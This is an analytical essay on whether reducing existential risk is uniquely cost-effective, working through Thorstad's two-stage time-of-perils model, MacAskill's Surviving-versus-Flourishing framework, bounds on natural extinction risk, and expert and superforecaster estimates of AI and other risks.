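*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023) examines the economics behind these forecasts. In the Malthusian model, people have more children as they grow richer, so population grows until natural resources limit it, much as Tarsney assumes. Economists generally think this model fails for modern societies, where fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. In the other standard models, social norms or the costs of raising children determine family size, and population doesn't grow to a resource limit.

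Alexandrie and Eden describe two ways in which resource-limited growth might return. Groups that tend to have many children could come to dominate the population, although other researchers dispute that this is inevitable. Advanced AI could also let machine labour and capital multiply until energy or land runs out. If some of those machines have experiences that matter morally, the population could grow by copying them, without being limited by human birth rates.

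Tarsney cites an estimate by Bostrom that computers using a star's whole energy output could run the equivalent of 10^25 happy human lives at a time, compared with 300 million in the version with human settlers. Using the larger figure raises the value of the research by more than 15 orders of magnitude in most of Tarsney's results. By the same formula, the research would be worth more than the health programmes even if the rate of catastrophe were 10 percent a year.

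If risk is high, an early jump in population raises the value of reducing it more than steady growth does. Suppose every century from the third onward is worth a million times *v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 64,000*v* at a risk of 20 percent per century and about 100,000*v* at 0.02 percent. The higher risk lowers the value by only about a third, because humanity has to survive just two centuries to reach the more valuable ones. A pessimist who expects high constant risk can therefore still assign astronomical value to reducing it, a possibility Thorstad's growth models leave out. This depends on very large digital populations being possible soon, and on their welfare counting.

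An estimate has to weight each of these possibilities by its probability. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that population halves every century and a 1 percent chance of the millionfold jump. At a risk of 20 percent, the expected value of the cut is about 640*v*. Nearly all of it comes from the millionfold jump, so the demographic forecasts barely affect the expected value even though they describe the most likely future. This calculation assumes that risk is the same on both paths, which may be wrong if the technology that makes digital minds possible is dangerous.

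### Whether a better future matters more than survival

If the value of later centuries can vary this much, people might do more good by raising it than by making those centuries more likely. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that the two kinds of work deserve roughly equal priority. Surviving, *S*, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The expected value of the future is then *S* × *F*.

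In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival, and its future if it survives is worth 10 percent of the best possible future. If the best future is worth 100 units, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8 units. Removing all the risk would raise the expected value to 10, a gain of 2 units. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80, a gain of 72 units, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best would do as much good as removing all the risk.

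The ratio of 36 comes from comparing complete solutions, which nobody can achieve. Adding one percentage point to *F* gains 0.8 units, while adding one to *S* gains 0.1, a ratio of 8. Raising either factor by a tenth of its own level, from 10 to 11 percent or from 80 to 88, gains 0.8 units, so the ratio is 1. The example shows that *F* has far more room to rise, but it doesn't show how much a given effort would raise it. MacAskill identifies this issue as the strongest argument against the approach.

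Forethought's *Supplement* gives rough estimates that Flourishing is about 100 times larger as a problem than Surviving and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Since the last two roughly cancel, multiplying the three gives Flourishing an advantage of about 100 to 1, much more than the rough equality the series argues for. MacAskill's more cautious conclusion seems wiser, because tractability is the least certain of the three estimates.

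Forethought concedes that the work may not produce results before superintelligent AI arrives. It replies that work on AI safety also looked hopeless in its early days, and that some decisions, such as who may own resources in space, will set precedents soon. The comparison with AI safety is good evidence that a neglected field can grow, but weaker evidence that people can influence the quality of civilization for centuries.

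The comparison depends heavily on whether the improvement lasts. Suppose risk is 20 percent in every century and *v* is the value of a century in the default future, which is worth a tenth of the best future. Raising *F* from 10 to 11 percent in all later centuries is then worth 0.4*v*, four times the 0.1*v* gained by cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the improvement lasts only one century, it is worth 0.08*v*, slightly less than the risk cut. At a constant risk of 2 percent, the permanent improvement is worth 4.9*v*, while the risk cut is still worth 0.1*v*. People who expect high risk to continue therefore have less reason to put Flourishing first than people who expect later centuries to be safe.

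The *Supplement* also argues that worlds in need of saving are likely to be worse than average. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk, or badly run, with *F* at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. If an action prevents a catastrophe, the world was almost certainly badly run, and the expected *F* falls from 10 to 1.9 percent. Saving the world is then worth about a fifth as much as it seemed. This assumes that the action removes the same proportion of the risk in both worlds. If it instead removes one percentage point of risk in either world, it is equally likely to save each, and the expected *F* stays at 10 percent.

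Another objection is to the starting figure of 10 percent. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge in the series that if most surviving societies would end up close to the best feasible future, there is more to gain from survival. They think only a narrow range of futures comes that close, partly because a society could seem wonderful to its members while wasting most of what it could achieve. Someone who thinks value levels off once people are free, healthy and numerous would put *F* much higher. At *S* = 80 percent and *F* = 90 percent, fully solving survival gains 18 units and fully solving flourishing gains 8.

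The *Supplement* assumes that *F* is positive, but the arithmetic does not guarantee this. A large future population could suffer, and Tarsney's estimate leaves out animals on Earth, whose welfare human civilization might raise or lower. MacAskill tentatively gives bad things such as suffering 4 to 10 times the weight of comparable good things. If good and bad futures are equally large, a weight of 4 makes the average value negative once the chance of a bad future passes 20 percent, and a weight of 10 does so at about 9 percent. MacAskill expects bad outcomes to be less common than missed opportunities for good ones. But if the average value were negative, preventing extinction would do harm on these models, and faster growth would increase the harm.

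## Estimating present risk and long-run survival

Many people have estimated existential risk for this century. Nobody can forecast in detail how the risk will change in later centuries, but mathematics shows which features of its path matter for long-run survival.

### What long-run survival requires

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) plots the hazard rate over time and treats the area under the curve as the cumulative risk, *H*. The chance of survival is S = e^(−*H*), so humanity has some chance of escaping catastrophe forever only if *H* stays finite over an infinite future.

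Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.223 per century, the equivalent of a 20 percent risk. The chance of survival then depends on the path:

| Path of the hazard rate | 10 centuries | 1,000 centuries | 1 million centuries | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10.7% | 1 in 10^97 | practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls like 1/*t* | 58.6% | 21.4% | 4.6% | 0 |
| Halves every ten centuries | 20.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
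| Halves every century | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

On the second path, the hazard rate after *t* centuries is 0.223/(1 + *t*), and *H* is 0.223 × ln(1 + *t*). In the long run, each tenfold increase in time adds about 0.51 to *H* and removes about 40 percent of the remaining chance of survival. *H* grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain even though the hazard rate falls toward zero. On the exponential paths, *H* levels off at 0.223 divided by the rate of decline. If the hazard rate halves every century, the limit is about 0.32, and the long-run chance of survival is e^(−0.32), or about 72.5 percent.

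If the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)^*p*, the chance of surviving forever is positive when *p* is greater than one and zero when *p* is one or less, which includes the 1/*t* path. When *p* is 1.5, for example, *H* approaches 0.446 and the chance is 64 percent.

This condition is a limited guide to expected value. On the 1/*t* path, catastrophe is certain, but the expected number of future centuries is infinite because the chance of survival shrinks so slowly. That path also gives better odds of lasting a thousand centuries than the path on which risk halves every ten centuries, even though only the second path allows survival forever. The universe will not support life forever, so an estimate of expected value should be based on the chance of surviving to the centuries that hold most of the value.

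### Natural risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's curve covers only human-made dangers. For natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, humanity's long past provides good evidence about the risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the yearly rate of extinction were high.

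If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be roughly one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it almost certain that the true rate is lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is one in ten, which gives a tighter but less secure upper bound. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 per year.

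An upper bound of 1 in 870,000 on the annual risk of natural extinction is about 0.01 percent per century. If humanity faced no other threats and the rate stayed constant, it could expect to survive at least another 870,000 years. The most cautious bound, 1 in 14,000 per year, is about 0.7 percent per century and implies an expected survival of at least 14,000 years.

One objection is that nobody could have made this calculation if humanity had died out early, so a long record might reflect luck rather than safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this by assuming that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. Suppose extinction usually comes within a thousand years, while the step takes a million years on average. The few species that reach the step will mostly have reached it early, so their records will be only about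 a thousand years long. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against high extinction rates. In the simplest version of the model, correcting for luck raises the bounds by less than a factor of two.

The correction becomes large only if the step takes an almost fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before modern behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia.

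Their bound of 1 in 870,000 per year is less secure than their treatment of luck. The genus survived for two million years, but several of its species did not. The typical hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, and one of the higher estimates of mammal extinction rates implies a lifespan of about 560,000 years. Some of these figures put the risk slightly above the bound, at up to 0.02 percent per century. The difference matters little for most purposes, because estimates of human-caused risk are hundreds of times higher.

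### Estimates of human-caused risk

No comparable record exists for nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or advanced AI. To illustrate how large such dangers could be, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been at least 1 in 3,000, over four times their most cautious bound on natural risk.

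Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk over the hundred years to 2120 is a personal judgement. He puts the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, from nuclear war at one in a thousand and from natural causes at one in ten thousand. These figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, so they should be higher than estimates of extinction alone.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over a year or two, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group of experts or superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments, revising their forecasts at each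 stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. Clancy converted the forecasts about future biotechnology into yearly risks and found that the extinction risk implied by the experts' forecasts was 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'.

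Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because nobody would soon prove them wrong. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only a little of the disagreement. In a follow-up survey reported by Rose Hadshar, the median expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.225 percent, a ratio of about nine. When both groups assumed that AI able to replace all human labour would arrive by 2070, the figures rose to 6 and 1 percent, a ratio of six.

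Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but later evidence gives little reason to prefer them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6 percent. Participants' short-run accuracy had no clear relation to their beliefs about existential risk.

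The experts may also not represent their fields. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and people already worried about extinction may be more willing to spend months forecasting it. Question wording can matter even more. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, the answers fell by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be smaller for tournament participants, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

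Surveys about AI produce a similar spread. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 with those of the audience at a Harvard event. The 1,321 researchers asked about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI gave a median probability of 5 percent. Their mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. The audience, who had chosen to attend, averaged 50.5 percent on a similar question.

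The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey in which a panel of experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2 percent if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of such a catastrophe at 12 percent and the chance of extinction at 3 percent. If the same ratio holds, the 2026 figure for rapid progress corresponds to an extinction risk of about 2.5 percent.

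Some people who work on AI safety give much higher numbers. In September 2026, CBS News reported that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next decade above 10 percent. Irving (2026), who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a figure of about 50 percent for the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME. Irving expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to settle the outcome.

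Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Irving would agree that the 50 percent figure is imprecise, since it is meant to convey that basic debates about AI remain unresolved. That makes it a poor measurement, but leaving AI out of the calculation would set its risk at zero, which has even less support. The figures are also hard to compare. Many experts give no time frame, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, and they mean different things by "doom". Shendruk quotes the Anthropic researcher's ten-year horizon and then restates it as "by 2030".

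Because there is little basis for choosing between the sources, using a range of estimates is more honest than using a single figure. At a constant risk of 1, 6, 17 or 50 percent per century, the future would be worth about 99, 16, 5 or 1 times the value of the present century, respectively. If an estimate covers only AI, the risk from other dangers also needs to be added.

### Arguments from past duration

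Some people try to avoid these judgements by estimating how long something will last from how long it has already lasted. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued that if someone observes a thing at no special moment, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime. There is then a 95 percent chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

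On Gott's argument, something that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting *t* more. The hazard rate is therefore 1/(*T* + *t*), another version of the 1/*t* path. The Lindy effect is a rule of thumb that the longer a book, an idea or anything else that does not age has lasted, the longer it is likely to go on lasting. It leads to the same kind of curve.

The estimate from Gott's argument depends on the starting date, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one date over another. The chance of an ending in the next century is 0.05 percent counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, about 2 percent counting from the first cities roughly 5,000 years ago, and 55 percent counting from the start of the nuclear age in 1945. The nuclear age, however, could end with disarmament instead of extinction.

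The Lindy effect applies when long survival is a sign of sturdiness. A book that people have read for two thousand years has outlasted many changes of taste, so it will probably outlast a few more. Humanity has survived many ice ages and diseases, but it has faced nuclear weapons for only about eighty years and has never faced an AI more capable than itself.

The lifespans of other species have the same limitation. Humans are in some ways harder to kill off than a typical mammal, because they are numerous, eat many kinds of food and live almost everywhere. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all these environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A wide range protects a species well against a local drought, but much less against a pathogen designed to spread everywhere. No other species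 has made such weapons, so the lifespans of species in the fossil record contain no information about the risk from them.

The lifespans of states and empires are weak evidence about extinction risk, because states usually end through conquest, revolution or merger, and most of their people live on under another government. States have faced dangers of their own making, and many lasted only a few centuries. This is similar to the average lifetime of about 450 years implied by the pessimist's constant risk of 20 percent per century. These lifespans may help to estimate how long a treaty or a safety agency will last.

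### Why this century's risk may not continue

Even a perfect estimate for this century would not give the risk for later ones. If a 10 percent risk of extinction recurred every decade, the chance of extinction within a century would be 65 percent. If Irving's 50 percent recurred every decade, humanity would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving the century. But Irving is describing the risk from one event, the development of AI smarter than people, so that risk would not recur every decade.

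Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, such as having nuclear weapons ready to launch, and it accumulates the longer the condition lasts. A transition risk comes from making a change, such as introducing a new technology. Applying a per-century risk estimate to later centuries makes sense for a state risk as long as the condition lasts, but for a transition risk only if similarly dangerous transitions keep coming.

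The tournament's forecasts for AI extinction suggest that the two groups expect different paths. Comparing the medians for successive dates gives a rough yearly risk for each period:

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly risk, 2030–2050 | Yearly risk, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |

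The experts' yearly risk falls after 2050, while the superforecasters' rises almost fivefold. The follow-up survey asked about extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming that AI able to replace all human labour arrives by 2070. The experts' median estimates were 6 and 7 percent, and the superforecasters' were 1 and 3 percent. These figures imply that, if humanity survives to 2100, the risk of extinction in the following century is about 1 percent according to the experts and 2 percent according to the superforecasters. A higher estimate for this century can therefore go with a lower one for the next, but this is weak evidence about the future because only 23 experts answered and medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's view.

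Many writers therefore model risk in two stages, with one level during the dangerous period and a lower one afterwards. Expected survival depends heavily on the second level. If every later century carried the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this century, humanity could expect about five more centuries if it survived this one. If the one-in-ten risk he assigns to AI occurred only once and the other dangers continued, later centuries would carry a risk of about 7 percent, and humanity could expect about 14 more centuries. Expected survival would approach the 8,700 centuries that natural risk alone would allow only if almost all the other human-caused dangers ended too.

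## Stating and calculating with the time of perils hypothesis

The idea of one dangerous stage followed by lasting safety is older than the models of it. The name comes from Sagan's book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). *High risk, low reward* quotes the passage, in which the civilizations that survive "safely pass through the time of perils". Sagan blamed the danger on power growing faster than wisdom. He also thought that every civilization must become spacefaring to survive.

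Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history" and added that humanity, if it acts wisely over those centuries, will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes the passage and argues that the present is not the hinge. His argument concerns influence, and a century could be extremely dangerous without giving its inhabitants unusual influence if nothing they could do would make it safer.

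In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that civilization will collapse by 2100 at 50 percent. People often cite this figure alongside estimates of existential risk, but survivors of a collapse might rebuild, so we can't simply use the figure as the value of *r*.

Ord calls the present period the Precipice. On his account, existential risk keeps rising as humanity's power outgrows its wisdom. Because this is "unsustainable", within a few centuries humanity will either protect itself or probably lose its potential permanently. Ord's goal is existential security, which means that existential risk is low and stays low. He wants humanity to become a society that never again poses such risks to itself.

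Ord is right that high risk can't go on for long without a catastrophe, so if humanity is still around in a hundred thousand years, it will probably have found a way to lower the risk. But this doesn't show that risk will be low for people who survive the next two or three centuries, since they may just have been lucky.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies Sagan's idea to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. For Amodei, humanity's "rite of passage" is the arrival of AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields. At the end he imagines species on thousands of worlds surviving industrialization and nuclear weapons, then facing thinking machines as their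 "hardest and final challenge". He thinks humanity has good odds if it acts carefully.

Amodei thought such AI might be a year or two away, so his dangerous period could be over in years or decades, while Sagan's successors usually speak of centuries. He gives much less support for the word "final". He also warns of dangers from the rapid scientific progress that AI would bring, such as radical changes to human biology, and mostly hopes that trustworthy AI will help people deal with them.

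### Three claims in one hypothesis

Statements of the hypothesis usually combine three claims: existential risk is higher now than it used to be, it will fall, and it will fall soon and by a large amount. The evidence differs greatly from claim to claim.

There is good evidence that risk has risen. The superforecasters' 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is low by the standards of this debate, but it is about a hundred times the upper bound on natural risk of 0.01 percent per century. Ord describes a near miss with a human-made danger in October 1962, when the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine near Cuba agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo at American warships. Their agreement would have been enough on the three other submarines in the group, but the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard this one, and he refused. No officer could have started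 a nuclear war before 1945, though nobody knows whether the war that might have followed this launch would have ended humanity's future.

The claim that risk will fall is less certain, and reducing risk has astronomical value only if the fall is both early and very large. Suppose risk drops from 20 to 5 percent per century after two centuries and stays there. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.34*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if risk never falls.

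Thorstad argues that pessimists' own reasoning suggests that risk will rise. They think risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, but later technologies will probably be even more powerful. Pessimists therefore need a further argument that humanity will soon learn to manage its inventions. This demand is fair, although the reasoning is weaker for transition risks, which can end once the change that causes them is complete.

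Some definitions of the hypothesis include more claims than others. *Time of perils*, an entry in the effective altruists' online wiki, says only that people now live in a period of unusually high risk. It also quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks the rate of catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. Thorstad's definition includes both the high risk now and a later drop in risk. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of Thorstad's article adds that each century is more valuable than the last, but this is an assumption about value and would be better kept separate from the hypothesis.

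Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) examines a much more specific version, in which AI with the wrong goals is the main danger and AI with the right goals ends it. To make work on existential risk overwhelmingly valuable, the paper says, four things must hold:

- risk is high now, and people can reduce it
- well-designed AI will bring risk down and keep it down
- the future will then be long, large and good
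- morality gives great weight to bringing that future about

The paper divides these into 18 smaller premises, such as that companies will have strong incentives to deploy advanced AI and that the lives of future animals will not be too bad. It presents them as a starting point and says the argument may not need all of them. Many are not about how risk changes over time. Someone could reject the premises about ethics or animals and still expect risk to fall, or expect it to fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so doubting the combined premises does not necessarily mean doubting the time of perils hypothesis.

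### The two-stage model

In Thorstad's model of the hypothesis, the risk per century is *r* for the first *N* centuries (the perilous period) and *q* in every century after that (the post-peril risk). If people survive the perilous period, their future is worth *W* = *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*, by the formula for constant risk. When *q* is 0.1 percent, *W* is 999*v*.

Humanity gets through the perilous period with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. The value of the future from today is then an average of two worlds, one stuck at the high risk forever and one already safe, weighted by that probability:

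V = [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] × *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)^*N* × *W*.

Suppose *r* is 20 percent, *N* is 2 and *q* is 0.1 percent. Humanity has a 64 percent chance of reaching safety, and the future is worth 0.36 × 4*v* + 0.64 × 999*v*, or about 641*v*. If the risk stayed at 20 percent, the future would be worth 4*v*.

As before, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth V × *fr*/(1 − *r*). Multiplying this out gives Thorstad's result:

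*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *W*.

The term before the plus sign is the value the action adds during the perilous period. The square bracket is the chance that a catastrophe happens within those *N* centuries, so this term cannot exceed *fv*. As the perilous period gets longer, the bracket approaches one and the term after the plus sign approaches zero, so the action's value approaches *fv*, the constant-risk result.

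The part after the plus sign is the value the action adds once humanity is safe, and Thorstad calls it the crucial factor. The action prevents a catastrophe this century with probability *fr*. Humanity then survives the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) and reaches a future worth *W*. In the example, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 0.04*v* during the perilous period and 15.98*v* afterwards.

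Thorstad's table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when *r* is 20 percent:

| Post-peril risk | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

The text of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives the value as 160 centuries for a two-century period and a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent. This is a slip, since both the formula and the table give 16. The value is 160 centuries when the post-peril risk is 0.01 percent.

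If risk stays constant, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth is worth about a hundredth of one life. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, the same cut is worth about 1.6 lives when the post-peril risk is 0.1 percent, and 16 lives when it is 0.01 percent. Depending on its cost, such an action might then compete with lifting several people out of poverty.

### How short and how safe

At a risk of 20 percent per century, each additional century of peril multiplies the crucial factor by 0.8, so the factor halves about every three centuries and falls to a tenth in a little over ten centuries. A tenfold rise in post-peril risk also divides it by about ten, so it weakens the case roughly as much as ten more centuries of peril. In the table, ten centuries of peril followed by a 0.1 percent risk give 2.8*v*, and twenty centuries followed by a 0.01 percent risk give 3.0*v*.

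Thorstad illustrates why it matters that the period is short by comparing two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The first faces this risk for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, while the second faces it for a year. The first has a 64 percent chance of surviving and should put a lot of effort into improving those odds. The second has less than one chance in 10^35 and would do better to enjoy the time left.

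The example makes the contrast vivid, but if each day stands for a century, a year at this risk represents a perilous period of 365 centuries, far longer than defenders of the hypothesis have in mind. A perilous period of five centuries corresponds to five days at this risk. The chance of survival is then 33 percent, and it still makes sense to work hard to improve it.

The Global Priorities Institute says the required conditions are a perilous period of less than 50 centuries and a post-peril risk of less than 1 percent. These are better read as outer limits than as targets, because at 50 centuries and 1 percent, the cut of a tenth is worth 0.1*v, the same as if risk never fell. For the cut to be worth even 16*v with a 50-century period, the post-peril risk would have to be about 1 in 45 million per century, around 5,000 times lower than the tighter bound on natural risk. To reach that level,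 people would have to protect themselves almost completely from asteroids and supervolcanoes as well as from each other.

Even the bottom row of the table requires a strong assumption. Its post-peril risk of 0.01 percent per century is about equal to the upper bound on natural risk, so it leaves little or no room for risk from human activity.

Growth in value can make up for some of this. Suppose the first safe century is worth *v*, the next 2*v*, and so on. With a two-century perilous period and a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent, cutting risk by a tenth is then worth about 16,000*v* instead of 16*v*. Growth helps the pessimist much more here than under constant risk because humanity is likely to survive long enough to benefit from it. But growth can't as easily make up for a very long perilous period. If the period lasts 50 centuries (*N* = 50), the same cut is worth about 0.5*v* even with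 this growth.

The model also allows comparisons between different kinds of work. In the example with a two-century period and a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent, removing all of this century's risk is worth 160*v*, and shortening the perilous period from two centuries to one is worth 159*v*. Work that speeds up the arrival of existential security can therefore be about as valuable as making a whole century safe, provided that hurrying doesn't add to the danger.

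Permanently lowering the post-peril risk by a tenth is worth 71*v*, more than four times the value of the same proportional cut this century. But the effect would have to last for hundreds of centuries. If it lasted only for the first ten safe centuries, it would be worth about 0.6*v*. When most of the risk is in the near future, a temporary reduction is worth most if it takes effect then.

In this model, humanity becomes safe after *N* centuries if it survives that long, whatever anyone does. In Ord's version, humanity has to change how it behaves to become safe. A society could survive for centuries without making that change, and *N* would then keep growing.

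### When a higher estimate of risk helps

In the two-stage model, a more pessimistic estimate of risk sometimes makes a cut in this century's risk more valuable, which it never did under constant risk. The crucial factor contains *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1). A higher *r* leaves more risk for the action to remove this century, but it also makes humanity less likely to survive the rest of the perilous period.

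The balance between them follows from the derivative with respect to *r*, which is

(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 2) × (1 − *Nr*).

If the perilous period lasts *N* centuries, the crucial factor rises with the risk per century, *r*, until *r* reaches 1/*N*, and then falls. The peak is at a risk of 50 percent per century for a period of two centuries, and at 10 percent for a period of ten. If the period lasts only the present century, there is no peak, and a higher risk always makes a relative cut in risk more valuable.

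For a cut of a tenth this century and a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent, the full formula gives:

| Risk during the perilous period | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0*v* | 1.0*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.8*v* | 0.7*v* |
| 5% | 4.8*v* | 4.1*v* | 3.2*v* | 1.9*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 20% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 50% | 25*v* | 3.2*v* | 0.2*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

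Someone who expects two dangerous centuries and raises their estimate of *r*, the risk per century during that period, from 5 to 20 percent should value reducing risk more than three times as highly. With twenty dangerous centuries, the same change should make them value it about a fifth as much. Thorstad writes that the value of reducing risk follows the same trends as the value of the world, which falls as *r* rises. For *r*, this is true only above the level at which the value of reducing risk peaks.

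The same result can be stated more simply in terms of humanity's chance of surviving the perilous period. When *r* equals 1/*N*, that chance is 25 percent if the period lasts two centuries, 33 percent if it lasts five, and never more than about 37 percent. So, roughly, greater pessimism strengthens the case for a relative cut as long as humanity has better than a one in three chance of reaching safety. Most people who defend the hypothesis seem to think the chance is higher than that; Amodei, for instance, thinks the odds are good.

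Measuring the reduction in percentage points removes this advantage. If *f* now stands for the number of points removed, the crucial factor becomes *f*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *W*, which never rises with *r*. Suppose the perilous period lasts ten centuries and the post-peril risk is 0.1 percent. Removing one percentage point this century is worth 6.4*v* if the risk is 5 percent and 1.4*v* if it is 20 percent. If only the present century is dangerous, removing one point is worth 10*v* at any level of risk, because humanity has no later dangerous centuries to survive.

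All of this assumes that a pessimist raises the estimate for every century of the perilous period. Suppose there are ten dangerous centuries at 20 percent risk each, and the pessimist raises the estimate for this century alone to 40 percent, perhaps because of AI. The value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth doubles, from 2.8*v* to 5.5*v*. If the risk is instead 40 percent in all ten centuries, the value falls to 0.5*v*. Whether a higher estimate of risk makes the work more important therefore depends on which centuries it covers.

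### Shorter steps and repeated dangers

Centuries are too coarse a unit for modelling a danger that might end in fifteen years. Muñoz Morán's model uses years instead and accepts any sequence of risks and values. In the report's worked example, the risk is 0.2229 percent a year (20 percent per century) for a hundred years and 0.01 percent a year after that. An action that halves the risk for the first five years raises the expected value of the future from 5,116.5 to 5,145.2 years of present human existence, a gain of about 28.6 years.

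The example covers only the first 10,000 years. This cut-off matters at these levels of risk, although Muñoz Morán suggests that it makes little difference. If humanity reached the safe period, it would still have a 37 percent chance of being alive at the cut-off. Without the cut-off, the same action is worth about 45 years.

Muñoz Morán also questions whether there will be only one perilous period. People who survive the dangers of AI might later face others, such as hostile aliens or a dying sun. Muñoz Morán calls each such hurdle a great filter, a term from the economist Robin Hanson, and treats the time of perils as the case with a single filter. One illustration has 100 dangerous years, then 500 calmer ones, then another 100 dangerous years, and then a long calm period.

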